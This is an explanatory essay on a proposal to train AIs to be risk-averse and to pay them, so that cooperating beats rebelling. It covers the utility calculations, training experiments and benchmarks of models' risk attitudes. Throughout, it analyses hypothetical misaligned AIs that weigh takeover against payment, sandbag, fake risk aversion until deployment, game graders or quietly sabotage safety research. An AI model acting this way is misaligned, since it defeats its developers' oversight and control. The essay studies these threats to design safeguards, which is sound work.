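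In the proposal's main example, α is .01 and the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. Success would bring it so much that its utility would be practically 1, and failure would leave it with nothing, so rebelling is worth .5. If it cooperates, its developers promise it x dollars, but it thinks there's only a 51% chance they will pay. Cooperating is then worth .51(1 − e^(−.01x)). The two options are equal when e^(−.01x) is 1/51, so x is 100 ln 51, or about \$393, and an offer of \$394 is enough to make cooperating the better option.

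That payment gives the AI 98% of the highest utility it could have. The rest of the universe would add only 2%, which isn't worth a slightly larger chance of ending up with nothing. At a discount rate of 10% a year, \$394 is equivalent to a wage of about ten cents a day.

If p is the AI's chance of a successful rebellion and t is its trust in payment, the offer has to exceed

$$x = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(1 - \frac{p}{t}\right)$$

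A risk-neutral AI, which values resources linearly, wants a fraction p/t of the universe instead:

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Trust in payment | Payment needed at α = .01 | Share of the universe a risk-neutral AI wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | \$12 | 11% |
| 50% | 90% | \$81 | 56% |
| 50% | 51% | \$393 | 98% |
| 90% | 91% | \$451 | 99% |
| 95% | 90% | no payment is enough | no payment is enough |

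In the last row, the AI is more confident of winning than of being paid, so no offer is large enough to stop it from rebelling, which is the same weakness the cap has. For example, if the AI is 99% sure of payment and 99.9% sure of a successful takeover, it gains at least .009 by rebelling, so it will rebel.

Forethought accepts this limit but replies that less powerful AIs will probably come first, possibly as earlier stages of the same training run. These AIs would have reason to suspect that a chance to take over is a test, or that someone is watching. Developers could pay them to admit to being misaligned or to help align their successors. The proposal is therefore a way to get through a dangerous period with some help, but it wouldn't permanently restrain a superintelligence. Under the same calculation, an AI could accept payment until p exceeds t and then rebel.

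The proposal therefore depends heavily on whether the AI trusts the developers' promise. It has good reasons for doubt, because developers control almost everything it sees, and they or their users may make it fake offers as tests. The proposal's remedies include actually paying the AI, both in training and in use, publishing the commitment, and keeping one communication channel free of fake offers. Small payments make the promise easier to trust, because developers can build a long record of making them and the AI can see that keeping the promise costs little.

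The AI's trust in its developers also protects against outsiders who want to hire it. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that its developers will pay it \$394, and at most a 50% chance that a stranger will pay it anything, the stranger can't outbid them even by offering the whole universe.

### How much risk aversion

An AI can be too risk-averse. Forethought compares cooperating, which gives a 51% chance of \$394, with stealing, which gives a 99% chance of \$10. When the AI's risk aversion, α, is .01, cooperating has an expected utility of .50 and stealing .09. Above an α of about .07, the AI prefers to steal, because \$10 already gives it most of the utility it can get and the theft is more likely to pay out.

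There is more room for error when α is low. At an α of .000001, the AI is nearly risk-neutral over a thousand dollars, but about \$3.94 million would still buy its cooperation in the main example. That is roughly \$1,000 a day, which is a lot for a chatbot but little for a superintelligence's labour. The proposal recommends paying every running copy of a model, even though this multiplies the cost, because copies may not care about each other's pay.

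With the exponential curve, unlike other kinds of risk aversion, the AI's existing wealth doesn't affect its choices. A coin flip for \$100 is worth about \$38 to it whether it owns nothing or a million dollars, so trainers can tell which answer to reward without knowing what the AI thinks it owns. An AI that turns down a bet once will also turn down a thousand independent copies of it, so expecting to face many similar choices doesn't make it risk-neutral. It would prefer a 51% chance of \$394 to a 50% chance of the universe, which looks absurd but breaks none of the standard axioms of expected utility.

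### Getting useful work

An employer may want an AI to take chances with the employer's money, and the AI's caution about its own money needn't prevent that. Hedge funds already deal with the same problem by giving cautious traders bonuses that reward bolder trades.

Payment might also discourage *sandbagging*, where an AI deliberately does a task badly. Suppose a misaligned AI could help safety researchers by settling a conjecture, but doing so would lower its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. The payment matters only in the 51% of cases where the rebellion fails. A risk-neutral AI would therefore need .01/.51 of the universe, or almost 2%, to do the task well, while the AI with α at .01 would need \$1.99. For work that nobody can check yet, such as much of alignment research, Forethought suggests paying later. If checking takes five years, the \$394 in the main example rises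 to about \$633.

One worry is that an AI that already has most of what it wants will stop trying. The proposal's answer is that a utility function describes choices between gambles, not effort, so an AI that doesn't mind work can work as hard for its thousandth dollar as for its tenth. This is correct but fragile, because even a very slight preference for doing something else would outweigh the value of an extra dollar to a wealthy AI. At α = .01, that dollar is worth about 1/20,000 as much to an AI with \$1,000 as to one with \$10. The proposal suggests training AIs to work equally hard at both levels of wealth.

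### Losses have no limit

The utility curve levels off for gains but not for losses. At α = .01, being \$500 in debt has a utility of about −147. The AI would refuse any bet with a 1% chance of that debt, however much it could win the other 99% of the time, because no winnings can have a utility above 1.

This matters most if the AI cares about something besides its bank balance. Suppose it values only human welfare and can convert money into welfare at a fixed rate. Forethought concedes that such an AI might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help people but would very slightly raise the chance of a hellish future, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out such a future.

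Payment also helps here. On an exponential curve, an extra \$394 makes any bad outcome about 51 times less bad, provided that the AI can still receive and spend the money in that outcome. If the AI expects to be able to do so with probability b, it will tolerate an instruction that multiplies the risk of catastrophe by up to 1/(1 − b). This limit is 2 when b is 50% and 10 when b is 90%. For the AI to tolerate an instruction that raised a tiny risk a thousandfold, b would have to be at least 99.9%.

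The proposal therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare, and recommends goals of following instructions within rules instead. That seems wise, but it makes the approach less attractive as a failsafe for AIs whose goals turn out wrong, because nobody can guarantee that a wrong goal will combine well with risk aversion.

### Can training produce it?

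Developers can train an AI on small gambles but not on real chances to take over the world, so its risk aversion has to carry over from one to the other. Suppose training produced an AI with the utility function

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-.01w} + \frac{w}{W}$$

where W is the wealth of the universe. In every gamble below \$1,000, the last term is practically zero, and the AI behaves exactly as its trainers want. But taking the universe is worth 2 to it, so a 50% chance of success is worth 1, while a 51% chance of ordinary pay is worth at most about .51. No test with ordinary sums could distinguish this AI from the intended one. An AI that already had large ambitions could also fake risk aversion until its developers put it to use.

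Forethought gives reasons to think that an AI is still likely to learn the intended curve. The formula is simple, and many different values of α would work. An AI can also learn risk aversion quickly, possibly before it can scheme. In one experiment, fine-tuning on 32 examples made OpenAI's GPT-4o choose cautiously. The AI's goal can even be a mistaken one, such as making paperclips, as long as it values paperclips in a way that makes it cautious about resources.

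The first direct test came from Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. (Elliott Thornley worked on this study and the next one, as well as on the proposal.) They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to choose cautiously when little was at stake, then offered it imaginary gambles for astronomical amounts. One option, "Cooperate", gave a good chance of a modest payoff. The untrained model chose it about 2% of the time:

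| Training method | "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Imitating worked answers | about 70% |
| Imitating worked answers, with some exact ties between options | about 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

The effect is large across 98 orders of magnitude, which is evidence against the simplest worry, that caution learned on small sums would vanish on large ones. But a model that turns down the safe option three times in ten isn't a failsafe, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The choices are also hypothetical, so they can't show what a model would do with a real opportunity.

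Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried describing the desired character to the model instead of training it on gambles. They wrote first-person statements, including one that the model is risk-averse but not timid, along with the formula for α = .01. A copy of the model with these statements in its instructions acted as the teacher. The student model answered open-ended questions about decisions without seeing the statements, and training shifted its answers towards those to which the teacher assigned higher probability.

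Two Gemma models, from Google, came to choose cautiously about as often as their teachers, while two Qwen models improved much less. The results differed when the researchers changed the format of the test, for instance by replacing numbers with words such as "unlikely" or asking the model to act through a software tool. The best character-trained version of each Qwen model then chose the intended option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for versions trained on the gambles. On Gemma, training on the gambles worked as well or better. So training on a described character can carry over to new formats better than training on gambles, though it did so for only two of the four models.

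Two side effects matter for the proposal. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question near the point where a correctly trained AI would be indifferent, and excessive caution makes petty theft attractive. All four models also came to prefer early rewards more strongly. At a discount rate of 50% a year, an AI would require about \$3,000 for work that its developers can check only after five years, compared with \$633 at 10%.

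### The risk attitudes models already have

Without special training, recent models have been moving away from the risk aversion the proposal needs. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a guaranteed number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20, and measured the guaranteed amount at which each model switched between the two. For OpenAI's full-size models, that amount rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as exactly risk-neutral.

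They attribute this to newer models increasingly just calculating the average payoff. Older models were closer to risk-neutral when they could reason before answering or see all the options together, both of which make the calculation easier. The trend isn't universal, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 stayed more cautious and gave less consistent answers, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose.

A second test varied the stakes. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average value, and Mikaelson and colleagues measured how much less than that average a model would accept for certain. The last two rows show what the exponential curve implies for the same gambles:

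| | Average value \$10 | Average value \$10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% less | about 8% less |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | about 5% less | about 15% less |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% less | about 24% less |
| Exponential curve, α = .01 | 1% less | 50% less |
| Exponential curve, α = .000001 | 0% less | 43% less |

These models do become more cautious as the stakes rise, but far too slowly. An AI on the exponential curve with α at .01 values money beyond the first few hundred dollars so little that it would accept a guaranteed amount about \$69 above the worse outcome instead of a gamble between two outcomes \$10 million apart. The real models would give up only a modest share of that \$10 million to avoid the gamble.

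Some of them are also more cautious when playing for a person than when playing for themselves. Claude Opus 5 valued the token gamble at 9.1 tokens when playing for itself and 8.0 when playing for a person, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, valued it at 9.6 and 7.8. The proposal needs AIs that are cautious with their own resources and take as much risk with everyone else's as the owner wants.

These results suggest that the kind of risk aversion the proposal relies on won't appear by itself. They don't show that current models would rebel for a large enough prize. The researchers caution that choices between lotteries may not predict how a model behaves as an agent, and imaginary tokens may be no incentive to a model.

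Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models in *AI as Decision-Maker* and found that ordinary alignment training, which tunes models to be harmless, helpful and honest, made them more risk-averse. A ten per cent rise in a model's ethics score went with a fall of two to eight per cent in its appetite for risk. This is compatible with the trend towards risk-neutrality if better calculation has outweighed the effect of the tuning. But such general caution would also apply to the user's money, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that it could discourage worthwhile financial risks.

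### Diminishing returns over many steps

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether models keep acting on diminishing returns over a long task, which a single lottery doesn't show. It used two small models that are now well out of date, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. At each of 100 steps, the model divided up to ten units between two stocks, A and B. Each stock gave a logarithmic reward, so adding to the smaller one always increased the total reward more. The model also lost points for letting the stocks become unequal. It could see every past action and reward.

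Both models tended to end up adding to one stock and neglecting the other. In one run, Claude divided its units sensibly for a few steps, then put all ten into A from step 11 to the end. It finished with 1,076 units of A and 154 of B. By the scoring rule, its last ten units earned about 0.9 points in A and would have earned 6.3 in B, before counting the loss for inequality. Adding an explicit hint about balance to the instructions made such failures less common but didn't eliminate them.

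The models were much better at keeping a single quantity near a target, so they could handle having "enough" of something. With two such quantities, they sometimes pushed one far past its target. GPT-4o mini once overshot a target of 100 by almost 11,000. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may be copying its own recent actions or falling back on a habit of maximising. If the first explanation is right, this is more a weakness in long tasks than a hidden tendency to seek resources, and much stronger models may no longer have it. Still, in these runs, telling a model about a curved reward didn't make it act in line with that reward.

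Designers of simpler agents can build diminishing returns directly into the rule that picks actions. In *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) did this for agents that had to deliver bottles without leaving dropped ones behind. They applied a curve to each objective before adding the two together, so that a large success on one couldn't easily make up for a failure on the other. Agents using one of these curves, exponential for losses and logarithmic for gains, learned one of the tasks faster than agents using an existing method based on thresholds. Language models have no such rule to edit, so their developers must rely on training.

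### Preferences that are already cheap

Training may give some AIs unintended preferences that developers can satisfy very easily, such as a desire for high marks from the program that grades their work. Developers could give such an AI top marks after every task, as long as they hadn't caught it undermining their control. They could even calculate the training update those marks would produce, but they wouldn't apply it to the model they use.

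Suppose developers promise the AI 95% of what it wants for behaving itself and up to 100% for excellent work. If it trusts the promise completely and a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, it gains by rebelling only if it's more than 95% sure of success. Risk aversion has much the same limit. This approach doesn't require developers to instil a new attitude to resources, but they do have to find out what the AI already wants. Asking may not work, since an AI that expects disapproval has a reason to deny wanting high marks.

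Satisfying the AI could also make it lazier, because only 0.05 now depends on how well it works. But an AI that badly wants high marks may produce research that looks good to the grader and is wrong, and removing that pressure might let it do the work properly. Developers can test on ordinary tasks which effect is larger.

Hidden ambitions are harder to test for. Suppose high marks make up 90% of what an AI wants and control of the world makes up the other 10%. If it is given high marks, it has to be more than 90% sure of success before it attempts an open takeover, since it would lose the marks if it failed. But where it sees no risk of getting caught, its marks are safe and only the ambition affects its choices. It might then quietly sabotage safety research that, without the ambition, it would only have done carelessly.
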